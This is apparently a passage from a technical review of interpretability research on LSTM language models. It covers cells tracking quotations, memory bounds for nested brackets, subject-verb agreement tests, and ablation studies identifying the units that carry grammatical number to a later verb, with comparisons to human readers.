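Karpathy and colleagues found the interpretable cells by looking at text coloured according to each cell's value. They published a few clear examples from networks with hundreds of cells. They did not measure how often the quote cell was on inside quotations and off outside them, or how many other cells would have passed the same test. With enough cells, some would appear meaningful over a short passage by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a cell that follows a quotation for 230 characters.

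Karpathy et al. (2015) did not ablate any cells, so the network may have used other cells to predict line ends, and the cell that tracked line length may have made little difference. Researchers later ablated the LSTM units that carry a subject's number (singular or plural).

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) introduced a tool for searching for such units more systematically. The user selects a stretch of text and a threshold, and the program lists the units whose values stay above the threshold throughout the stretch. It then searches a large body of text for other stretches where many of the same units exceed the threshold. If the user selected a noun phrase and nearly all the matches are noun phrases, the units may be related to noun phrases.

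As a demonstration, Strobelt and colleagues trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units on an artificial language of parentheses and digits. Parentheses had to match and could nest up to four deep. Digits could appear anywhere, but each had to equal the nesting level at its position, as in 0(1(2(33)2)1)0. The units' values changed mostly at parentheses. When the user selected the start of a stretch at level four, several units were on, and the search returned other level-four stretches of various lengths.

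The network had evidently learned to represent depth, but the digits weaken this as evidence of anticipation. Each digit must match the current depth, so the network would have to represent depth to predict the next symbol even if no parenthesis ever needed closing.

Their results on real text partly confirm the 2015 findings. In text, they rarely found a single unit with a clear meaning, except for units that tracked quotes, brackets and commas. Patterns across many units were more informative. In an LSTM trained on newspaper text, clearly different sets of units were on during noun phrases and verb phrases. Single units were also meaningful in an LSTM trained to predict the next chord in rock and pop songs. Some switched on at the start of a standard chord progression and stayed on, over varying numbers of chords, until it resolved, much as the quote cell stays on until the quotation ends.

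Strobelt and colleagues state that the tool cannot confirm or reject a hypothesis about what units represent and is meant to provide clues for further analysis. Like the coloured text, it shows only correlations between a unit's value and the text.

### The length of a translation

A translation network has to end its output at a suitable point, so the relevant length, unlike that of a line, includes text it has yet to write. In an encoder-decoder system, one LSTM reads the source sentence and passes its state to another, which writes the translation word by word until it produces an end marker. Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016), in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, found that a collection of hidden units in such systems had learned to control output length.

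When the decoder writes its first word, any information in its state about the length of the translation concerns future output. Such information is closer to a representation of upcoming content than what the line-length cell tracks. But the length of a translation depends heavily on the length of the source, which the encoder has read in full. Here too, the network could time the ending just by counting the words it has read and the words it has written.

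Later work found that models control length less strictly than their outputs suggest. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) investigated why translation systems give high probability to a translation with no words. One cause is label smoothing, a training method that keeps a model from being fully confident in the correct word. If it held every correct word to a probability of 0.9, a 20-word translation could have a probability of at most 0.12, because the word probabilities multiply. The probability of an empty output depends only on the end marker.

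The other cause is that sentences of every length end with the same marker, which makes the marker very frequent. Shi and colleagues argue that sharing it across lengths raises the relative probability of ending immediately. A network can therefore produce translations of sensible length when it generates them word by word, yet still assign too high a total probability to one that is far too short.

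### How much memory nested brackets require

A model needs only one bit to track whether it is inside a quotation and a rough count to track line length, but nested brackets of several types take more memory. After "([", the next closing bracket must be square and the one after it round, so the model has to remember the order of the open brackets. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) proves how large a recurrent network's state must be to do this.

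They consider strings of correctly nested brackets of k types, with at most m brackets open at any time. The limit on depth is realistic for language, where clauses rarely nest more than three deep, and no network with a finite state could handle unlimited nesting. A network counts as generating the language if, for some fixed threshold, it gives every legal next symbol at least that probability and every illegal one less.

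The memory needed at any point is the list of brackets still open, which computer scientists call a stack, with the most recent bracket on top. For two types and a maximum depth of three, the possible stacks are:

| Brackets open | Possible stacks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the empty stack | 1 |
| 1 | ( or [ | 2 |
| 2 | ((, ([, [( or [[ | 4 |
| 3 | every sequence of three | 8 |

That makes 15 stacks. Telling 15 possibilities apart takes log₂ 15, or 3.9 bits, so just under four.

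As in Shai and colleagues' toy process, the network can't merge two contexts just because they allow the same next symbols. After both "([" and "[[", the next symbol can be either opening bracket or a closing square bracket, but the continuation "])" is correct only after "([", and "]]" only after "[[".

Much of this information does not affect which symbols can come next. With k = 2 and m = 3, the legal next symbols depend only on which bracket is on top, if any, and on whether the stack is full. This gives five situations, which take 2.3 bits to distinguish. The remaining 1.6 bits matter only for later symbols, but any recurrent network that generates these strings correctly must still hold them.

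In general, there are kᵐ full stacks alone, and a state of d units with p bits each can take at most 2 to the power dp different values. The state therefore needs at least

d ≥ (m × log₂ k) / p

units. This bound holds for any method of updating the state, however much computation it uses. Hewitt and colleagues also proved that recurrent networks can come within a constant factor of it. Their LSTM construction needs 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m units, where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and a plain recurrent network needs twice as many. For two types and a depth of three, that is 6 units for the LSTM and 12 for the plain network. A general method that gives each possible stack its own unit soon becomes impossible. With 100,000 types and a depth of three it would need about 10²⁰ units, and the LSTM construction needs 150.

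The construction uses the LSTM's gates to build a stack inside the memory cells. It divides the cells into m slots, one for each level of nesting. In the string "([])", the network works as follows:

1. At "(", the input gate opens only for slot 1, which stores a round bracket.
2. At "[", the input gate opens only for slot 2, which stores a square bracket. The forget gate stays at 1 for slot 1, so the round bracket remains.
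3. At "]", the forget gate closes for slot 2 and erases it.
4. At ")", the forget gate closes for slot 1, and the stack is empty.

At every step, the output gate passes only the top of the stack to the hidden state h. While the square bracket is open, h contains "square", which the network needs for its next prediction, and the round bracket is stored only in the cell content c. When the square bracket closes, the round one appears in h. The network thus keeps what it needs later separate from what it needs now, as with the subject's number in the idealised cell described earlier.

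No experiment on this language could separate memory from prediction, because the stack of open brackets, read from the top down, is also the list of closing brackets still to come, in order. The stack does not specify when each closing bracket will come, since new pairs can open in between until the depth limit is reached. The matching first and last letters of the embedded Reber strings also make memory and prediction impossible to separate.

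A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. In a short experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs of exactly the size given by their formula, with 2 to 128 bracket types and a maximum depth of three or five, and tested them on strings up to twice as long as any in training. After 20 million training symbols, the error in predicting the type of closing bracket, averaged over distances from the opening one, was below 0.0001 in every configuration. With many types and greater depth, the training strings contained only a small fraction of the possible stacks, so the networks cannot have just memorised each stack. Hewitt and colleagues did not examine whether the trained networks internally used the slots of the construction or some other arrangement.

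These results make it unlikely that limited capacity caused the LSTM's decline on distant braces in the Linux code. There is only one type of curly brace, so tracking braces to a depth of five means distinguishing six levels, which takes 2.6 bits. The Linux networks had hundreds of cells, but they also had to predict variable names, comments and everything else in the code. In addition, training propagated errors back only 100 characters, and the line on which a long block will close is hard to predict from the preceding text.

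## How well LSTMs predict the number of a verb still to come

Unlike an opening bracket, which is easy to recognise by its character, the subject of a verb still to come has no distinctive mark in English. To predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", a network has to identify "keys" as the noun the verb must agree with and store its number. Linzen and colleagues built a test around this problem in 2016, and later researchers adopted it as a standard measure of how much syntax a language model has learned.

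### The agreement test

The experimenter cuts a sentence just before a present-tense verb and gives the model the part before the cut, called the preamble. The model passes if it gives the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the incorrect one, even if some other word gets a far higher probability than either.

Sentences from Wikipedia can contain several attractors. For example, "the ratio of men who survive to the women and children who survive" requires "is", although the three nouns after "ratio" are plural. Random guessing would get half of the sentences wrong, and always choosing the singular would get 32 per cent wrong, the share of plural subjects in the corpus.

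Hard sentences are rare, so Linzen and colleagues kept 90 per cent of their 1.35 million preambles for testing. In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) counted the attractors in a test set from the same source. Of its about 1.2 million sentences, 94.7 per cent had no attractor between subject and verb, and only 561 had four.

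### Direct training and next-word training

Linzen and colleagues first trained an LSTM with 50 units on agreement alone. After each preamble, it had to classify the upcoming verb as singular or plural, without predicting the word itself. It made errors on 0.83 per cent of test sentences. With four attractors, its error rate rose to 17.6 per cent, but a network that saw only the nouns had an error rate of 84 per cent on such sentences, so the LSTM must have learned something from the other words.

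The LSTM relied heavily on small words that mark structure. With one attractor and no relative clause, it made errors on 3.2 per cent of sentences. The error rate rose to 9.9 per cent when the preamble had a relative clause that began with a word such as "that", and to 25 per cent when that word was left out, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

Single units in this network help distinguish memory from prediction. After "The toys of the boy", the next verb must agree with "toys". After "The toys that the boy", the next verb belongs to the relative clause and must agree with "boy". One unit kept the number of the first noun throughout the "of" phrase, but in the relative clause it reset at "that" and then followed the number of "boy". Another unit stored the main subject's number throughout. The network therefore had separate signals for the next verb and the main verb, at least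 in short phrases. In longer ones, the effect of "that" on the first unit wore off. The separate signal for the next verb is less surprising than it would be in a language model, because this network was trained specifically to predict the next verb's number.

A network of the same size, trained to predict the next word, did much worse. It made errors on 6.78 per cent of all sentences, more than the network that saw only nouns. In a post about the paper by Kuncoro and colleagues, Jia (2019) puts the next-word network's error rate at 33 per cent with one attractor and 70 per cent with four. A rate above 50 per cent is worse than chance, which means that the attractors misled the network.

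Fifty units may be too few to predict a vocabulary of 10,000 words and also track agreement. Linzen and colleagues therefore tested a language model from Google with two layers of 8,192 units and about a billion parameters. With one attractor, the Google model's error rate was 28.5 per cent, compared with 32.6 per cent for their small model on the same sentences. With four attractors, the Google model did worse than a baseline that always chose the singular.

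They concluded from the difference that an LSTM can learn agreement but that next-word training alone is not enough, and they recommended adding direct training on grammar. If they were right, a recurrent network trained only to predict the next word would seldom retain a subject's number when other nouns come before the verb.

### Four languages and nonsense sentences

In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) reached a more favourable conclusion with a stricter test. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model might choose "bark" because it has learned that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To remove such clues, the researchers replaced every content word with a random word of the same grammatical type and form, so "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance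 and finds". They made nine nonsense versions of each original sentence.

They trained LSTMs as language models on Wikipedia text in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, using 90 million words per language and a vocabulary of 50,000. For each language they tried 68 variants and averaged the results of the five that best predicted held-out text. The English network they released has two layers of 650 units each, and several later studies examined its internal states.

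In every test sentence, at least three words separated the word that determines the number from the word that must match it. For comparison, the researchers also trained an LSTM that processed only five words at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of original sentences | 119 | 41 | 373 | 442 |
| Five-word LSTM, original | 81.8 | 70.2 | 90.9 | 91.5 |
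| Full LSTM, original | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| Five-word LSTM, nonsense | 78.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| Full LSTM, nonsense | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |

The full LSTM did better than the five-word version in every language, so its state must have carried useful information from further back. Accuracy fell on nonsense sentences but stayed well above chance. Meaning and familiar word combinations therefore explain only part of the LSTM's accuracy.

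The English figures are the least certain. There were 41 original sentences, so each one is worth 2.4 percentage points. Some were also ambiguous. In "if you have any questions or need", for example, "need" could also be a noun. The constructions tested also differed among the four languages. The English sentences had subjects separated from their verbs by a clause, and pairs of verbs joined by a conjunction. The Italian sentences included adjectives that had to match nouns, and the Russian ones did not test agreement between subjects and verbs.

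Native Italian speakers took the same test, choosing between the singular and plural forms. They were right on 94.5 per cent of original sentences and 88.4 per cent of nonsense ones, only two to three points above the LSTM. The same sentences tended to be difficult for people and the network, and both were less accurate on sentences with more attractors.

### Why the conclusion changed

Gulordava and colleagues also ran their English LSTM on the 2016 test sentences. It made far fewer errors than Google's model and came close to the network trained directly on agreement. Kuncoro and colleagues obtained a similar result with a 350-unit LSTM. The table compares error rates, and those for the two language models come from Jia.

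| Network | No attractors | One attractor | Four attractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training on number, 50 units | under 1% | 4.1% | 17.6% |
| Language model, 50 units | 7% | 33% | 70% |
| Language model, 350 units | 1.3% | 3.0% | 13.8% |

The larger language model was not trained directly on agreement, yet on sentences with four attractors it did slightly better than the small network that was. Learning to predict the next word can therefore provide enough training signal for a model to learn agreement.

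Kuncoro and colleagues attribute part of the change to the number of units. Going from 50 to 150 units reduced agreement errors considerably but changed perplexity by only about 10 per cent. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, so a lower value means better prediction of text as a whole. Agreement across attractors affects so few words that a network can be poor at it and still predict text almost as well.

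Google's model was much larger than either of the later LSTMs, so size can't explain its failure. Its training text, mostly news, doesn't seem to explain it either, since Jia reports that a language model trained on the same billion-word collection had an error rate of only 20 per cent with four attractors. Gulordava and colleagues point to careful tuning but leave open which differences mattered.

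Kuncoro and colleagues also tested a recurrent neural network grammar, which predicts a sentence's syntactic tree along with its words and combines each finished phrase into a single vector. The top-down version opens a verb phrase before it chooses the verb, while the bottom-up version groups words into a phrase only after producing them. With four attractors, the top-down version had an error rate of 8.9 per cent, compared with 9.7 for the bottom-up version and 14.1 for an LSTM. Kuncoro and colleagues describe top-down construction as the most anticipatory, but its advantage over bottom-up amounts to about five of the 561 test sentences, much less than the advantage of either version over the LSTM.

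### Copying the first noun

A network could pass many agreement tests simply by giving the verb the same number as the first noun. Kuncoro and colleagues found that the first noun was the subject in about 80 per cent of sentences with several attractors. Testing on nonsense sentences doesn't rule out this strategy, because the replacement words keep the original order of singular and plural nouns.

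Overall accuracy can't show whether the LSTM uses syntax or copies the number of the first noun. Copying would fail on at most a fifth of these sentences, and on fewer if the first noun sometimes has the right number by coincidence. The 350-unit LSTM failed on about 7 per cent of sentences with two to four attractors, which might reflect syntax or a combination of copying and other clues. Kuncoro and colleagues therefore tested sentences in which the first noun no longer indicated the subject. The LSTM's errors increased, which suggests that it had relied partly on the first noun.

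LSTMs did not consistently rely on the first noun to predict the verb's number. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, wrote pairs of sentences that differ by one word, with only one sentence in each pair being grammatical. A later review, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), reports that LSTMs were nearly perfect on simple agreement but much worse on sentences such as "The farmer near the parents smiles", even though matching the verb to the first noun would have given the right answer.

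Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, found another shortcut, which concerns the end of a clause. They compared people with LSTMs trained directly on verb number. People made slightly fewer errors after a subject with a relative clause, such as "The demo tape that promoted the rock singers", than after one with a prepositional phrase, such as "The demo tape from the popular rock singers". The networks made far more errors after the relative clause than after the prepositional phrase.

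To find out why, Linzen and Leonard lengthened the relative clause in "The lion that the tigers ate" by changing "the tigers" to "the hungry tigers" and then to "the extremely hungry tigers". The next verb must be plural before "ate", to agree with "tigers", and singular after it, to agree with "lion". As the clause grew longer, the networks wrongly chose the singular more often before "ate", but made fewer errors after it. They seem to have learned that relative clauses are usually short, and to have treated the clause as more likely to be over with each additional word. They therefore anticipated the end of the clause, but based this more on its length so far than on whether its verb had appeared. The networks were not trained to predict the next word, so the result may not hold for language models that were.

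The clearest evidence of shortcuts in language models comes from French. In *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021) tested participles that must agree with an earlier object. In "Le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées" ("The number of offers that the director has accepted"), the participle is plural because "offres" is. They listed four rules that ignore syntax: agree with the first noun, with the last noun, with the last word marked for number, or with the majority of such words. In this sentence, all four rules wrongly give a singular participle.

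LSTMs were right on 96.4 per cent of sentences for which all four rules worked, but on only 34.9 per cent of those for which none did. The rule of agreeing with the last noun was more accurate overall than the LSTMs, at 88.6 per cent against 80.8. Replacing the content words with random ones lowered the LSTMs' accuracy by less than three points, so a model that does well on nonsense sentences may still rely heavily on surface clues. A preference for the singular may explain some of the failures, since the LSTMs got 96.4 per cent of singular participles right but only 51.6 per cent of plural ones.

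In response to the shortcut objection, Lakretz and colleagues point to a unit in the 650-unit English LSTM that tracks syntactic structure and helps control the storage of number. This is compatible with the evidence for shortcuts, because a network can have a syntactic mechanism and still use surface clues when that mechanism fails.

### Reading the number before the verb

All these scores measure the prediction at one point, just after the last word of the preamble. They do not show how the LSTM represented the number before the verb, or where it lost the number when it made an error.

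Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained probes to predict the main verb's number from the English LSTM's activations at earlier words. In sentences where the LSTM chose the right verb, probes of the second layer's memory cells were right 91 per cent of the time, averaged over all positions, compared with 65 per cent in sentences where it chose the wrong one.

They then trained a separate probe for each position, using sentences with five words between subject and verb, and tested each probe at all the other positions. A probe trained at the subject worked poorly on the words after it, but probes trained on the words in between worked at one another's positions. So the network changed how it stored the number after the subject and mostly kept the new form until the verb. The network could have turned a fact about the noun into a requirement for the verb, but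 it could equally have just moved the noun's number into more durable storage.

When the LSTM was going to choose the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and the following word, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below chance. Giulianelli and colleagues interpret this as a complete loss of information. But with only two possible answers, a probe that scores below chance usually predicts the opposite number, presumably the attractor's.

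*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) describes a network that read Basque sentences in both directions and learned to recover missing suffixes. Even when the network chose a wrong suffix, probes could often find the information needed for the right one, so not every agreement error starts with a failure to store that information.

To test whether the LSTM used the number information that the probes detected, Giulianelli and colleagues changed its state during a sentence. They paused it after the subject, compared the probes' predictions with the verb's true number, and shifted the activations slightly to reduce the probes' error. The LSTM then processed the rest of the preamble as usual. Its accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on the 41 original sentences (three more correct) and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on the 369 nonsense sentences (18 more correct).

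The correction uses the right answer, so it tests cause and effect but is not a usable way to improve the model. Its effect was selective in one example, where the LSTM slightly preferred "suggest" to "suggests" after "An official estimate issued in 2003". The correction at "estimate" reversed this preference and lowered the log-probability of "suggest" by 0.74, but changed those of "in" and "2003" by less than 0.03.

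This is good evidence that the state after the subject influences a verb several words later, with little effect on the words in between, but weaker evidence that the network stored the number specifically for later use. A verb could have come directly after "estimate", as with "keys" in the earlier example, so the number was already useful for predicting the next word. Giulianelli and colleagues did not make the same correction at a word such as "in", where a verb could not come next.

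## The units that carry subject number to the verb

Giulianelli and colleagues shifted many of the English LSTM's activations at once, so their correction could not show which units carry the subject's number to the verb. Lakretz and colleagues set each of the LSTM's 1,300 units to zero in turn, and each time measured how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

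They generated artificial sentences, which let them change one feature at a time. The simplest had the form "the boy greets the guy". Others had adverbs before the verb, or a phrase such as "near Pat" or "near the car" after the subject. For sentences with two common nouns, they generated 600 examples of each combination of singular and plural.

### Two units out of 1,300

Ablating unit 776 or unit 988, both in the second layer, had a far larger effect than ablating any other unit. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for some sentence types. A dash means the ablation lowered accuracy by less than 10 per cent.

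| Words before the verb | All units | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| the boys near Pat | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |

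Unit 776 mattered only when the subject was plural, and unit 988 only when it was singular. Without the relevant unit, the network did little better than chance at choosing the verb's number after "the boy near the cars" and "the boys near the car". The main findings also held in networks trained from other random starting points and with other settings.

When no other noun came before the verb, the network was almost always right, and with up to two adverbs, ablating any single unit did little harm. With a longer gap, as in "the boys openly and deliberately", ablating unit 776 reduced accuracy from 99.3 to 79.2 per cent, even without an attractor.

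Removing the plural unit lowered accuracy on the Wikipedia sentences from 2016 from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, but removing the singular unit had no similar effect. This may be because the network defaults to the singular, so that a singular subject needs less storage. The table partly supports this, since removing the plural unit lowered accuracy even when both nouns were plural, while removing the singular unit had little effect when both were singular. Lakretz and colleagues suggested that the default is plural. The intact network did better on "the boys near the car" than on "the boy near the cars", and English plural verb forms are more frequent because they double as infinitives. Later experiments on Italian networks found a clear singular default.

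### From "boy" to "greets"

The singular unit works much like the idealised cell described at the start, except that it stores its number as a negative value. In "The boy near the cars greets the guy", it clears its old content and stores the new value at "boy". At "near", the input gate is closing but still lets a little through. The gate is shut at "the" and "cars", so the plural noun can't overwrite the value. At "cars", the output gate opens so that the value can be used to predict the verb.

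If the subject is "boys", the singular unit's input gate stays shut, and the plural unit goes through the same steps instead.

The partly open gate at "near" is the only clear departure from the ideal. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that it helps with compound nouns. In "the boy scouts", the verb has to agree with the second noun, so closing the gate right after "boy" would store the wrong number. The delay in closing may also explain why the cell's value was below −1 just before the verb. Each step adds a value between −1 and 1, so a cell that had just been cleared could not fall below −1 in a single step.

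The stored value affects the verb through the output layer, which has a weight from every unit to every word in the vocabulary. Unit 988 has negative weights to singular verb forms and positive ones to plural forms. Suppose, for illustration, that the cell holds −1.1 and the output gate is fully open, which gives a hidden value of about −0.8. A weight of −1 to "greets" then adds 0.8 to its score, and a weight of +1 to "greet" subtracts 0.8 from its score. This difference of 1.6 multiplies the odds of "greets" over "greet" by about five.

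The two units also suppress each other. The weights from each unit to the other's input and forget gates are positive, but an active unit has a negative value, so its effect on those gates is negative and tends to close them. This makes the output layer less likely to receive both numbers at once.

The ablations kept a unit at zero for the whole sentence and measured only the choice of verb, so they don't show when the network needed the number. But the input gate is shut from "the" onwards, so the value that reaches the output layer at "cars" must already have been in the cell at "the", where no verb could come next. This is better evidence that the network stores number for later use than the correction by Giulianelli and colleagues at "estimate", where a verb could have come next.

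### Units that follow the latest noun

The network got easy sentences right without units 776 or 988, so other units must also carry number. To find out how long they carry it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the subject's number from the activity of all the other units at the subject, then applied the probe to their activity at later words. They used only sentences in which the two nouns differed in number.

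They scored the probe on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is consistently wrong. After "the boy", the score stayed fairly high up to the second "the". It fell to zero around "cars", which means these units now represented the plural. The same probe stayed accurate throughout when applied to either long-range unit.

Ten units in the second layer each clearly distinguished singular from plural at the subject and switched when a noun of the other number appeared. Their output weights also separated singular from plural verbs. Ablating all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten did.

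These short-range units help predict the next word, because a verb can come straight after a noun. The number they hold is therefore what Wu and colleagues call a breadcrumb. The network has also learned a second way of storing number, in the long-range units, which helps only when something comes between the subject and its verb. If those units had merely retained the same information as a side effect, one would expect them to switch at "cars" too.

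Both kinds of unit influence the choice of verb, but after "the boy near the cars" the long-range units favour a singular verb and the short-range units favour a plural one. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units almost always held the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb. They did not measure how often, but if the observation is right, many agreement errors come from competition with the short-range units and not from losing the subject's number. The observation also suggests another explanation for the failures studied by Giulianelli and colleagues, whose probes fell below chance after an attractor. Those probes read many units together, and most of the units with number information may have switched to the attractor's number while one or two still held the subject's.

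### Unit 1150 and the unfinished dependency

The long-range units need some signal to tell them when to keep their content, since their gates treat "cars" differently from "boy" although both are nouns. Lakretz and colleagues looked for this signal among units that track sentence structure. As a measure of structure they used syntactic depth, the number of phrases that are open at each word:

| Ten | really | ecstatic | cousins | of | four | teachers | are | quickly | laughing |
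|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The count falls from 6 to 2 at "are", because the long subject phrase is complete.

Depth usually increases with position in the sentence, so a unit that only counted words would appear to track it. The test therefore used 4,033 words from the seventh to the twelfth positions, with depths from three to eight spread evenly over those positions. A linear regression on the hidden states of all units accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in depth on held-out data (R² = 0.85).

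A few units had unusually large weights in this regression. Ablating them together lowered accuracy on sentences with attractors more than ablating random sets of the same size did, although the difference for "the boys near the car" was not quite significant (p = 0.052).

One of these units, 1150, had a particularly clear pattern. Its activity rose from the subject until the main verb, then dropped abruptly. It stayed high through an intervening relative clause with its own verb, and through two intervening nouns and two intervening verbs, so the drop was not a response to just any verb.

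Unit 1150 also has exceptionally strong connections to the gates of both long-range units. The table gives each weight as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the average incoming weight.

| Weight from unit 1150 to | Plural unit (776) | Singular unit (988) |
|---|---|---|
| forget gate | +8.1 | +11.2 |
| input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

A gate adds up its weighted inputs and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. A total of +4 gives 0.98, for example, and −4 gives 0.02. While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so these units keep their stored number and new nouns don't overwrite it. After the main verb, unit 1150 becomes negative and the effect reverses, so the number units can clear their content and store the number of another subject.

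These connections make it unlikely that the subject's number survives only because forget gates stay near 1 by default. The gates close and open at particular points in the sentence, and one of their strongest inputs comes from a unit that tracks the sentence's structure. Such a unit is also hard to explain if the network only copies the first noun's number, although the network could still rely on that shortcut in other sentences.

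It is less clear how much the network depends on unit 1150. A later review, *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* (Lakretz, Dehaene and King, 2020), calls its connections crucial for writing and erasing number. But ablating unit 1150 alone did not reduce agreement to chance, whereas ablating 776 or 988 did. Ablation sets the unit to zero, where it sends neither signal, and the remaining inputs to the gates may be enough to keep the number in place. A more direct test would be to make the unit negative halfway through a sentence and see whether the number units lose the number they store.

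### Number and gender in Italian

A circuit found in one network could be an accident of its training. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) therefore looked for long-range units in 20 Italian LSTMs. Gulordava and colleagues had released one of these networks. The other 19 had the same design and were trained on the same 80 million words of Wikipedia, but started from different random weights.

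In the released network, unit 815 had the largest effect. It stores both numbers, with positive values for plural and negative for singular, whereas the English network has a separate unit for each. Removing it lowered accuracy from 94 to 75 per cent for plural subjects with a singular attractor, but only from 98 to 95 per cent for singular subjects with a plural attractor. No single ablation reduced any of the Italian networks to chance accuracy, so their number storage is less concentrated than in the English network.

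The researchers next ranked the units by their individual effects and removed them cumulatively, starting with the most important. For plural subjects with a singular attractor, every network's accuracy fell to chance before four units had been removed. When more units were removed, average accuracy fell to about 10 per cent, meaning the networks chose a singular verb about nine times out of ten. The networks therefore default to the singular, and the long-range units mainly carry the plural.

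In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit had gates that worked as in English. The input gate opened at the subject and then closed, and the forget gate stayed high until the verb. Seven of these units stored both singular and plural, like unit 815. The researchers did not look for a counterpart to unit 1150 because they lacked the Italian resources to do so.

Italian adjectives also agree in gender, as in "il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" ("the boy next to the mother is handsome"), where "bello" is masculine because "bambino" is. The networks stored gender in much the same way as number. With three units removed, average accuracy was 56 per cent for masculine subjects with a feminine attractor and 52 per cent for the reverse, so neither gender was a clear default. In the released network, the main gender unit is separate from the main number unit, and its output weights distinguish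 masculine adjectives from feminine ones. The network therefore stores separately the features that determine the form of later words, rather than simply keeping a copy of the noun.

### Two subjects waiting for their verbs

Because the network has so few long-range units, Lakretz and colleagues expected it to have trouble storing two numbers at once. In "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", the network has to remember the number of "son" until "avoids", and it also has to remember the number of "girl" past "fathers" until "loves". If the long-range units are already storing the number of "son", only the short-range units are left for "girl", and they switch to plural at "fathers".

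The prediction applies only if both dependencies are long and open at the same time. The experiment therefore compared four sentence structures, with 4,096 Italian sentences of each. The table gives translated examples and the network's results when the two subjects differed in number and any attractor was plural.

| Structure | Example | Embedded verb | Main verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the boy loves | almost no errors | not tested |
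| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | almost no errors | not tested |
| Nested, short | The son that the boy observes avoids | many errors, but better than chance | better than chance |
| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | worse than chance | better than chance |

The activity of unit 815 fits these results. In the successive sentences, its activity returned to about zero after "says", and the unit then stored the number of the second subject. In the nested sentences, the unit held the number of "son" until the main verb, even when the clause in between had a subject and verb of the other number.

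The network made more errors on the embedded verb than on the main verb, even though the embedded verb is closer to its subject. Distance alone therefore can't explain the errors. In the short nested sentences, no other noun comes between the embedded subject and its verb, so the short-range units still hold the right number when the verb arrives. The prepositional phrase "next to the fathers" puts another noun between them, and the short-range units no longer hold the subject's number.

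In the long nested sentences, the network usually predicted the form of the embedded verb that agreed with the main subject, so it was not merely guessing. The long-range unit was storing the main subject's number for the main verb, but the stored value also affected the embedded verb, which came first.

The network's error rate also depends on whether the subject of the nested clause is a noun or a pronoun. Lakretz, Dehaene and King report that the English network's error rate was 22 per cent higher on "The boy that the mother likes is smiling" than on "The boy that she likes is smiling". People also find such clauses easier when one subject is a pronoun. A limit on the number of long-range units doesn't predict this difference, so it can't fully explain how the network handles nested clauses.

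The explanation also does not carry over directly to transformers. They keep a vector for every earlier word, but *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, 2022) reports that they too fall below chance on long embedded dependencies.

### The same sentences for Italian speakers

If the brain uses a similarly small set of cells for long-distance agreement, people might have the same difficulty. Lakretz and colleagues also tested this, showing sentences of the four types to 61 native Italian speakers, one word every half second. Each participant saw 540 sentences over two sessions. A third were correct, a third had one verb with the wrong number, and the rest were fillers, some with other kinds of error. Participants reported any error they noticed and learned after each sentence whether they were right.

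The researchers counted how often people missed a verb with the wrong number. When the two subjects in a nested sentence differed in number, errors increased more on the embedded verb than on the main verb, as in the network. This held for both short (p = 0.02) and long (p = 0.008) embedded dependencies.

The second prediction failed. Lengthening the embedded dependency made the network much worse when the subjects differed in number, but the corresponding increase in people's errors was not significant. On the embedded verb of the long nested sentences, people were still slightly better than chance (p = 0.028), while the network was worse than chance. This suggests that people can remember two subjects' grammatical numbers at once, though not very reliably. The comparison with chance is rough, because people who tend to accept sentences will miss more errors regardless of what they remember.

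The network also had to predict the verb's form from the preceding words, while the participants judged a verb they had just read. Some theories of human reading hold that readers who reach a verb search their memory for a matching subject, and make errors when they retrieve the wrong noun. People who rely on such a search could judge the verb correctly without having predicted its number, whereas the network's errors were errors of prediction.

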